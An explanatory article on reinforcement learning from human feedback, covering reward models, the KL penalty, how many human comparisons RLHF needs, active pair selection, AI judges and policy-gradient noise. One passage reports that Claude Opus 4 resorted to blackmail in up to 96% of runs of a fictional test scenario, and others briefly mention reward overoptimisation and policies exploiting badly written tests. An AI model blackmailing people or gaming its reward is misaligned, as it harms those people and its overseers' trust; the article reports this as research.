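# Known drawbacks of reinforcement learning from human feedback: sample inefficiency, training instability, the starting checkpoint and annotator effects

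## How RLHF trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that the second model scores its responses higher. The method suits tasks where most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a rule for one. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and by 2022 were using it to build general assistants.

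*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern that most later work follows. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. RLHF is also expensive and unstable because of how its stages fit together.

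### The stages

Most accounts divide RLHF into three stages, or four if collecting comparisons is counted separately from training the reward model on them. The figures below are from InstructGPT.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A pretrained model; about 13,000 prompts with example responses | The supervised checkpoint |
| Collecting comparisons | Several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts | Human rankings of those responses |
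| Fitting the reward model | The rankings; a supervised model to start from | A model that scores any response |
| Optimising the policy | The supervised checkpoint; the reward model; about 31,000 prompts without human labels | The final policy |

In supervised fine-tuning, annotators write example responses, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in them. The result is the supervised checkpoint, which affects every later stage. OpenAI's annotators mostly compared responses from supervised models, and the reward model and the policy both started from supervised models. The policy is the language model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. A frozen copy of the checkpoint also served as the reference model, and training penalized the policy for moving away from it.

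The next step is to collect comparisons, which are human judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so between 6 and 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are correlated, because one person made them all for one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into a single dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data.

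The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. To fit it, researchers need a formula that connects scores to choices. Most use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If response A scores 1 point above response B, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 points gives 88%. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) expresses the same relationship by equating the score gap with the log-odds of the preference. Adding 10 points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own example responses averaged 0.

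Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and in the second case the correction to the score gap is about 2.7 times as strong. A mistaken label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore causes a larger correction than a label that confirms it.

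Some laboratories now prefer a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about the responses before it scores them. NVIDIA's researchers used one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing several studies in which such models generalised better than traditional Bradley-Terry models.

The last stage needs prompts but no new human labels. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Training maximises this quantity:

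expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's probability for it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model contributes about 2.3 nats, so if β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.23-point difference corresponds to a preference of only about 56 to 44, so a clear lead in score easily outweighs the penalty.

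The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. It was trained on responses like those of the supervised checkpoint, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them. Without the penalty, training can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. However, the best policy under this objective is a reweighted version of the reference model, so a weak checkpoint can limit the result.

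### One collection or several rounds

A team can collect all its comparisons once, using responses from the supervised checkpoint, and train on that fixed set. It can also work in rounds, where annotators compare responses from the latest policy and the team then retrains the reward model and the policy. Ouyang and colleagues described this iterative process, although most of their comparisons used responses from supervised models.

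A fixed set of comparisons is cheaper, and other teams can reuse it. It also suits direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But a fixed set becomes outdated as the policy changes and makes new kinds of mistakes that no annotator has judged. Collecting comparisons in rounds supplies on-policy data, meaning responses from the current version of the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term a little more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Lambert considers such data particularly important but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

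Training in rounds requires logistical planning. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches for six weeks. The early batches go mostly toward calibration, and the team hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. A smaller contract like this costs about $500,000. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies with products to maintain rarely stop after one pass; they keep revising the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

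### Simulated annotators

At those prices, few researchers can afford to experiment on the process itself. Testing the effect of ten times as many comparisons, or of getting a quarter of the labels wrong, would require paying people again for each condition. Many experiments therefore use a simulated annotator, also called a gold reward model, which is a large reward model whose scores the experimenter treats as the truth. The gold model labels the pairs, a second reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the second model. The gold model can then score the policy's responses at every step, so the experimenter can see how the learned score diverges from the "true" score.

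This design helps isolate the causes of failures. If a failure appears even with a perfectly consistent annotator, human inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) similarly argues that the reward model is imperfect even with an ideal annotator, because the comparisons cover only some of the possible prompts and responses and because training itself introduces disturbances.

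An experiment that uses a gold model in place of human annotators does not reliably predict what people would do. A gold model usually gives the same answer to the same pair every time, whereas the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Experimenters can flip labels at random to imitate carelessness, but many human errors are not random. Lambert lists several habits that pass from annotators into models, including preferences for long answers, flattery and certain openings. A gold model may reproduce some of these habits, but they then count as quality in the experiment. The gold model may also have a similar architecture and pretraining data to the reward model that imitates it, which probably makes it easier to imitate than a person. For these reasons, the shape of a curve from such an experiment is more reliable than the number of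 comparisons on its axis.

Models also replace human annotators outside of experiments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a public training recipe, used an existing open reward model for every reward and bought no new labels, partly so that others could reproduce the work. It used the prompts from a well-known preference dataset but not its human labels. This avoids the expense of new labels, but it provides no known true reward to compare against and no independent check on whether people would like the result.

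### Verifiable rewards

Much recent research on reinforcement learning for language models doesn't use preferences. With verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model. It compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs generated code against tests. NVIDIA's training data for the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) included 2,847 problems from past programming olympiads. Software compiled and ran each solution, then returned 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

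The policy update carries over to RLHF. The policy still has to generate responses, and the same algorithms still use rewards to adjust the probabilities of those responses. These algorithms include PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Evidence about the resources needed to generate responses, or about updates that ruin a training run, is therefore relevant in both settings.

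Evidence about the reward mostly does not carry over between RLHF and training with verifiable rewards. A code test requires no comparisons and no annotators, who might disagree. It does not become less accurate as the policy drifts, although a policy can still exploit a badly written test. A reward model gives graded scores, so it usually scores one poor response above another. A pass-or-fail check returns only zeros on a problem that the policy never solves, which leaves GRPO no difference between responses to learn from. Dependence on the starting model may therefore look worse under verifiable rewards than it would in RLHF.

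Training set-ups also differ. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), researchers trained NVIDIA's model on five sets of tasks, one at a time, with no supervised stage and no KL penalty. One run raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. NVIDIA had already put the model through supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that the stage is unnecessary. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective holds the policy near its starting point, so drift measured in such runs is weak evidence about drift in a standard RLHF run.

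### Human preference data in 2026

The training recipes that companies publish now rely heavily on verifiable rewards and use RLHF for qualities that cannot be checked automatically. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA made training on verifiable rewards the primary stage of reinforcement learning, then applied RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For the 3.5 version, it ran both together and scored each sample with a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. It also trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final model then learned to imitate this teacher on 20% of the prompts in one stage and 30% in the next. NVIDIA did not use RLHF for the small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

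Even when a model assigns the rewards, these systems still depend on human choices. The reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano learned from HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements, as well as votes by visitors to the public comparison site Arena and some synthetic safety data. RLHF probably persists because it is hard to build a reliable verifier for many realistic language tasks, according to Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*.

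Companies with closed models disclose less. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, so people still make such choices, but the card does not disclose how much weight they carry. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, describes earlier training in more detail. When the company trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training used ordinary chat-based RLHF data, which included no tool use. That had been enough for chat but not for models acting as agents, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one fictional test scenario. Anthropic has since added training on documents about the values it wants Claude to have, on advice about ethical dilemmas and on a wider range of situations.

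It is hard to establish how far other companies have taken the same approach. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about how they run it. Lambert considers the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown.

### The four drawbacks

In *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023, revised March 2026), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning and see several advantages in RLHF. Choosing between two responses is easier than writing one, so annotators can judge answers better than any they could write themselves, and their choices vary less than their writing does. The policy also learns from comparisons between its own responses instead of having to copy text that may contain facts it lacks, which Zhao and colleagues expect to reduce fabricated statements.

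RLHF has several drawbacks, including the "sample inefficiency and training instability" it inherits from classic reinforcement learning. It relies on a strong supervised model as its starting checkpoint. It also places human annotators inside a complex, repeated optimisation process in which small decisions have large effects. The survey names three such decisions: which prompts to use, how to schedule reward model and PPO training, and how to set the hyperparameters (values that researchers choose by hand, such as β).

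*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, used only responses with the model's written-out reasoning in RLHF. Its developers found that including responses without reasoning as well helped training converge and slightly raised some benchmark scores. But it damaged instruction following so badly that they could not fully recover the gains from the earlier training stage, which used verifiable rewards.

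Zhao and colleagues cite no experiment for the drawbacks listed in their survey, and they say in a footnote that this part is somewhat subjective and rests mainly on their own opinions and experience. Other reviewers agree with much of it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar list that includes sample efficiency, stability and the expense of human feedback. But this agreement is weak evidence, because none of the reviews measures the drawbacks.

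Reviews disagree about the sample efficiency of RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) rates it as more sample-efficient than supervised fine-tuning, though it too counts unstable training as a serious difficulty. The disagreement may partly come from different uses of the word "sample", which can mean a judgement made by a person or a response generated by a computer. A method could easily need few of one and many of the other.

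## How many human comparisons RLHF needs

RLHF needs many human comparisons because each choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and annotators' mistakes and disagreements reduce that further. Published counts rose from 700 comparisons per task in 2017 to about 65,000 in 2020. Experiments from 2026 suggest that better methods could cut the number about tenfold, but the evidence comes mainly from simulated annotators.

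### The information in one comparison

Suppose that either of two responses is equally likely to be the better one, and that an annotator picks the better one with probability p. The vote then carries this much information about which response is better:

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the vote. An annotator who is always right leaves no uncertainty and so supplies one full bit, while one who guesses supplies no information.

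The Bradley-Terry formula gives p for any gap in score. The last column of this table shows how many independent votes on the same pair it takes for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time.

| Gap in score | Chance that a vote is right | Information per vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits | about 45 |

For small gaps, the information from each vote is roughly 0.18 times the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Small gaps are common in RLHF because both responses often come from the same policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), annotators chose the best of four texts. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25%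 expected from guessing.

Agreement rates can be used to estimate roughly how much information a dataset of comparisons contains. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On a subset of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time, and each judgement would provide about 0.36 bits of information. At that accuracy, the whole dataset would contain about 3 kilobytes of information about which summaries were better, roughly a page of plain text. This little information can still change a model's behaviour because the reward model starts from a language model that already represents many qualities of text.

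Raw comparison counts overstate how much information rankings provide. A ranking of nine responses counts as 36 comparisons, but it carries at most about 18.5 bits because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders. Lambert describes the usual correction, which is to keep all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training batch and average their loss, so that a prompt with more responses does not get more weight.

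### Published counts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons per task and Atari-playing agents with 5,500 per game. Annotators watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns.

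*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used 3,400 and 6,800 labels per game. Its annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. At that error rate, each label still carries 0.53 to 0.71 bits of information, more than a typical label on text, which may be one reason a few thousand were enough.

Language tasks needed more comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 choices to train a model to continue stories in a positive or a descriptive style, and 60,000 to train one to summarise. Each choice was among four texts, so it could provide up to two bits of information. Quadrupling the style data to 20,000 choices made no clear difference. Annotators preferred the resulting model to the one trained on 5,000 choices only 52% of the time for positive style and 53% for descriptive style.

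The same researchers ran a simulation in which a classifier of positive and negative reviews replaced the annotators. Training needed 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices to do nearly as well as training directly on its score. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on the goal. People liked the results of 5,000 choices, but closely reproducing a known reward took several times as many.

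The roughly 33,000 rankings used for InstructGPT in 2022 amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, many of them redundant. Later counts are harder to find. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has published all of its human preference data along with an account of how it gathered them. Among recent releases of such data, NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets are the largest.

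These counts show how many comparisons teams collected, which may be more than they needed. Lambert thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that they never use in a final model. The test comparing 5,000 choices with 20,000 is unusual because it used human annotators to check whether a smaller dataset would have been enough.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated annotator

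In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how far better methods could reduce the number of comparisons. They report that earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reduced the number by a factor of two to five. They started from a supervised checkpoint of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths, plus 1,000 for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

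Each training prompt supplied one comparison, made by a simulated annotator. The annotator was a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the policy. It sampled each choice using the Bradley-Terry probability, so unlike most simulated annotators, it could choose differently when shown the same pair again.

The researchers compared four methods:

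| Method | When the models are updated | Which responses the annotator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all comparisons | Two random responses from the supervised checkpoint |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 comparisons, starting again from the checkpoint | Two random responses from the latest policy |
| Online | Every 64 comparisons | Two chosen at random from 16 responses by the current policy |
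| Information-directed exploration | Every 64 comparisons | The two of those 16 whose comparison should be most informative |

To find informative pairs, the researchers attached 100 extra heads to the reward model to estimate its uncertainty. A head is a small network that turns the large model's internal representation of a response into a score. Each extra head combines a part with fixed random weights and a part that training adjusts. The heads initially give different scores to the same response, and training on comparisons brings their predictions closer together. The extra heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

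For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of the 100 heads scores the responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns its scores into a probability that one response would beat another.
3. The algorithm calculates the variance of the 100 probabilities for every pair.
4. The annotator compares the pair with the highest variance.
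5. The choice updates the main reward model and then the extra heads. The policy trains on the main model's scores.

A pair has high variance when the heads' predictions differ widely, which is different from the heads predicting a tie. Suppose the heads predict, on average, a 50% chance that response A beats response B. If all 100 heads predict 50%, the variance is zero, and the result of a vote would provide no useful information because every head gives both outcomes the same chance. If half the heads predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but one group must be badly wrong. A single vote carries about 0.53 bits about which group that is.

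In one of the researchers' examples, the model had to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a vote between these different answers would help show which one people prefer.

With information-directed exploration, RLHF needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the policy that offline RLHF produced with 200,000. Some of this gain came from using the current policy's responses rather than from choosing which pairs to compare, since the periodic and online methods also beat the offline method with random pairs. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar benefit with human annotators, who 71% of the time preferred the summariser trained on comparisons collected throughout training over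 one trained on a fixed set. Asghari and colleagues had to add a small constant to each update to stop online training from collapsing.

The tenfold figure measures how quickly the policy learned to satisfy one simulated annotator. That annotator supplied the training labels and judged the final responses, and no people checked the result. Real people may be harder to learn from. On most of the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tested, human feedback did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated labels, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. But their simulated annotator made no mistakes, so the difference might be smaller with a simulated annotator that makes random errors.

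The method also replaces human work with computation. It generates 16 responses for each comparison and another 16 for a second prompt used only to update the policy. Other teams will find the result hard to check, because Asghari and colleagues chose not to publish enough detail to reproduce it.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also projected that one million comparisons with their method would match one billion with offline RLHF. They fitted this curve to the results of each method:

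w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the supervised checkpoint after n comparisons. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b controls how fast it rises from there. Each tenfold increase in n divides the loss rate, 1 − w, by 10^b.

Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline comparisons that would match n comparisons with the new method. The gain grows in proportion to n^(r − 1), where r is the new method's b divided by the offline method's b. A gain of 10 at 20,000 comparisons and 1,000 at one million implies that r is about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. With the same gain of 10 at 20,000 comparisons, an r of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at one million, and an r of 1.5 only about 70.

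The projection is less reliable for offline RLHF than for the new method. It extends the new method to one million comparisons, five times the number of training prompts in the experiment, but extends offline RLHF to one billion, 5,000 times the largest offline run. The curve also has no ceiling below 100%. An offline reward model learns only from the supervised checkpoint's responses, so additional labels could stop helping long before a billion. In that case, no number of offline comparisons would match the new method, and the gain could not be meaningfully quantified. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues in which far more preference data brought only insignificant improvements.

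Extending the curve towards 100% has a further problem. The win rate is an average of Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it can approach 100% only if the simulated annotator scores the policy further and further above the checkpoint on nearly every prompt. A lead that large may reflect the simulated annotator's quirks more than any improvement people would notice. The experiment supports a tenfold saving in this setting, and perhaps suggests that the saving grows with more data, but the figure of 1,000 is speculative.

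### Choosing which responses to compare

Since the beginning of modern RLHF, researchers have used disagreement between reward models to choose which pairs annotators compare. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed annotators the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

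*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from selecting which comparisons to label. The study used DPO to train four models, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on fresh comparisons of each model's own responses. Its selection method kept the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies. With the same number of labels, this did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

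Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B, keep its general ability. When it was trained on random pairs for harmlessness, it lost much of that ability in some runs. With one judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90. With selected pairs, accuracy stayed almost unchanged (+0.06 points), but the win rate did not improve.

These results do not directly contradict those of Asghari and colleagues, who measured disagreement between reward heads instead of uncertainty in the policy. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and trained without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a separate reward model and found that it could not compete with their online method. Selection may therefore work only with a good estimate of uncertainty about the reward.

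Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models, used each rule to choose two, and had a language model judge them. They then used each dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. This table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's comes from RewardBench 2.

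| How the two responses were chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| One from a large Qwen model, one from a small one (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For training the policy, choosing the most uncertain comparison was clearly worse than choosing at random. For training the reward model, it beat random choice by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. Pairs with a large expected gap worked well for both the policy and the reward model. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones.

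Large gaps between responses help DPO even when the winner is predictable and the vote provides little information, because DPO also learns from the text of the two responses, raising the probability of one relative to the other. DeltaQwen shows this most clearly. It used no judge and always labeled the larger model's response as better, yet it produced the best DPO policy. It also produced by far the worst reward model, probably because every pair came from the same two models.

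Part of the advantage of large gaps depends on the benchmark. The biggest improvements came on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality that relies on an AI judge. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random pairs, a smaller but still clear difference. Random pairs also did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that near-ties are the most informative pairs. Their method keeps a confidence interval for the score gap of every pair and collects more votes on a pair only if its interval includes zero. Otherwise the winner is clear, even if the interval is wide. They prove that the number of labels this approach needs depends on how close the actual pairs are, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the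 worst case. The proof assumes that the score gap is a linear function of known features and that no pair is exactly tied.

The two recommendations differ because they serve different goals. Zhao and Jun want to identify the winner of every pair, and close pairs need the most votes. Melikidze and colleagues want a better policy, which may improve faster by learning to avoid clearly bad responses than by learning to separate two good ones. A team that wants its reward model to make fine distinctions therefore has reason to collect some close comparisons, even though each provides little information.

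Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also favoured close pairs. In a simulation with no language model, they estimated the hidden scores of 100 items by pairing them as in a Swiss chess tournament, where players with similar results meet. Their best version needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing did better only with more than 17,500. The method favours pairs with a predicted result near 50%, so it does not distinguish true ties from pairs it has little information about. That matters less when each item is compared many times, but in RLHF annotators often see a response only once, so the saving may not carry over.

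### Whether RLHF needs deliberate exploration

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, under certain assumptions, RLHF does not need to seek out informative responses, although most of these methods assume it does. Their algorithm fits a preference model to the comparisons so far and adopts the best policy under that model, without adding a bonus for uncertainty. It then draws one response from this policy and one from the reference model, obtains a comparison and repeats.

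The proof relies on the KL penalty. Under the penalty, the best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response's probability can change by at most a factor of exp(1/β) in either direction, so the best policy can still produce any response that the reference model can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy can drop an action entirely. A mistaken low estimate may then go uncorrected because the policy never tries the action again.

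Wu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the successive policies fall short of the best one. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whereas the best earlier result for general preferences had it growing with the square root. For a fixed dataset with adequate coverage, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the error takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

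However, the regret bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and rewards are between 0 and 1. A response that became 22,000 times less likely would still be possible in theory but might never appear in practice. The proof also assumes that the true preference model is among the algorithm's candidates. The result describes how the number of comparisons needed grows as the target becomes stricter, but a team cannot use it to work out how many to buy.

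Experiments with exploration bonuses have shown modest gains. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a bonus that is larger for pairs of responses that differ in ways earlier comparisons have rarely covered. They represented each pair as a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity.

After three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their method won 74.1% of comparisons against the supervised checkpoint on held-out prompts, while online DPO without a bonus won 72.5%. The same reward model supplied the training labels and judged these comparisons. The benefit was larger on some other tests. In a coding experiment that used test results instead of an annotator, the model solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems with the bonus and 14.5% without it.

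This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' theory, since ordinary sampling achieved most of the improvement. The larger benefit that Asghari and colleagues report could come from their better uncertainty estimates, their larger number of prompts or the details of their algorithm. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

### AI-generated labels

Another way to reduce the number of human comparisons is to have a model make them, and Lambert says many new teams do so. An AI judge costs less than human annotators, and it can label a new policy's responses as soon as the policy produces them, without the wait for a vendor's weekly deliveries. Melikidze and colleagues had their judge score all 30 responses to each of roughly 60,000 prompts, about 1.8 million in total, which few research groups could pay people to do.

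Some automatic labels don't need a judge. In maths, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For instructions such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g, Lambert describes generating one response with the instruction and one without it, then labelling the first as the better response to the full prompt.

The main disadvantage of an AI judge is that its mistakes are systematic. If annotators make independent mistakes, additional votes tend to cancel them out, so 11 votes can settle a comparison that one vote cannot. But asking the same model 11 times mostly repeats its mistakes. If a judge favours long answers, a larger dataset only trains the policy more reliably to favour them.

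Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, both to label comparisons and to evaluate the trained policies. The policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with their supervised checkpoints, but some lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Policies trained with stronger reward models had lower win rates and lost less accuracy. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence of quality when the model that evaluates the policies also labeled their training comparisons.

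Choosing comparisons actively could make such errors worse. Melikidze and colleagues warn that their method may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges. If the reward model has learned to favour a certain style, it will predict large gaps between responses that differ in that style, and methods such as DeltaUCB select pairs with large predicted gaps.

In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared human labels with an automatic reward. They trained one model on 5,000 human choices about positive style and another on an unlimited number of scores from their review classifier. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. The classifier was far weaker than current judges, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about AI feedback today. But the classifier had been trained on product reviews and was used to score story continuations, and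 an AI judge can fail in the same way on responses unlike its training data.

Reported label savings can also omit the human data used to train a simulated annotator. For example, Asghari and colleagues' figure of fewer than 20,000 comparisons excludes the human feedback that trained theirs.

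## How many generated responses the policy update uses

Once a team has trained its reward model, the policy update needs no new human labels, but it needs many responses from the policy because each score is a noisy guide to how the policy should change. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 16 responses to each of 1,024 prompts per batch, for a total of up to 16,384 responses. At 16 responses per prompt, a single pass through their 200,000 prompts would take more than 3 million responses.

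### The policy-gradient estimator

Each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that should raise the expected reward. Nobody can calculate this direction exactly, because it is an average over every response the policy could write. The algorithm estimates it from a sample instead. For each sampled response, it computes

(r(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

and then averages the results. The terms are:

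- x is the prompt, and y is a response that the policy generated for it.
- r(x, y) is the response's score. In RLHF, this is usually the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.
- b(x) is the baseline, an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the response.
- ∇ log π(y | x) is a gradient. For each parameter, it gives the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the parameter increases.

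Moving the parameters along the gradient makes the response more probable. The difference between score and baseline determines the size and direction of the move, so responses that score above the baseline become more probable and the rest less probable. PPO and GRPO both build on this estimator.

A small example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and the better one scores 9 and the other 8. One parameter controls the choice, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is the score times this value, which gives +4.5 for the better response and −4.0 for the worse one. The average, +0.25, is correct, but half of the estimates have the wrong sign, and it takes about 289 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the average.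 Subtracting a baseline of 8.5 from each score makes the estimate exactly +0.25 for both responses.

No baseline removes all the noise in a real model, which has billions of parameters and countless possible responses. But subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient estimate, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every response's score doesn't change the gradient on average. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the ideal baseline is the policy's true expected score on the prompt. PPO trains a value model to predict this score, while GRPO estimates it by averaging the scores of several responses to the prompt.

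### One score for hundreds of tokens

The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the estimator multiplies every token's gradient by the same number. If a 400-token response scores below the baseline because of one wrong date, the update makes all 400 tokens less probable in that context, including the 399 that were fine. The good tokens become more probable again only because they also appear in other responses that score well.

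A response's score is weak evidence about any one of its tokens. As a rough calculation, if 400 tokens contributed equally and independently to the score, the correlation between one token's contribution and the total would be 1/√400, or 0.05. A correlation that small would need about 1,600 responses to reach twice its standard error. Training needs fewer in practice, because tokens are not independent and what the policy learns about dates on one prompt carries over to others. Still, longer responses generally make it harder to tell which parts affected the score.

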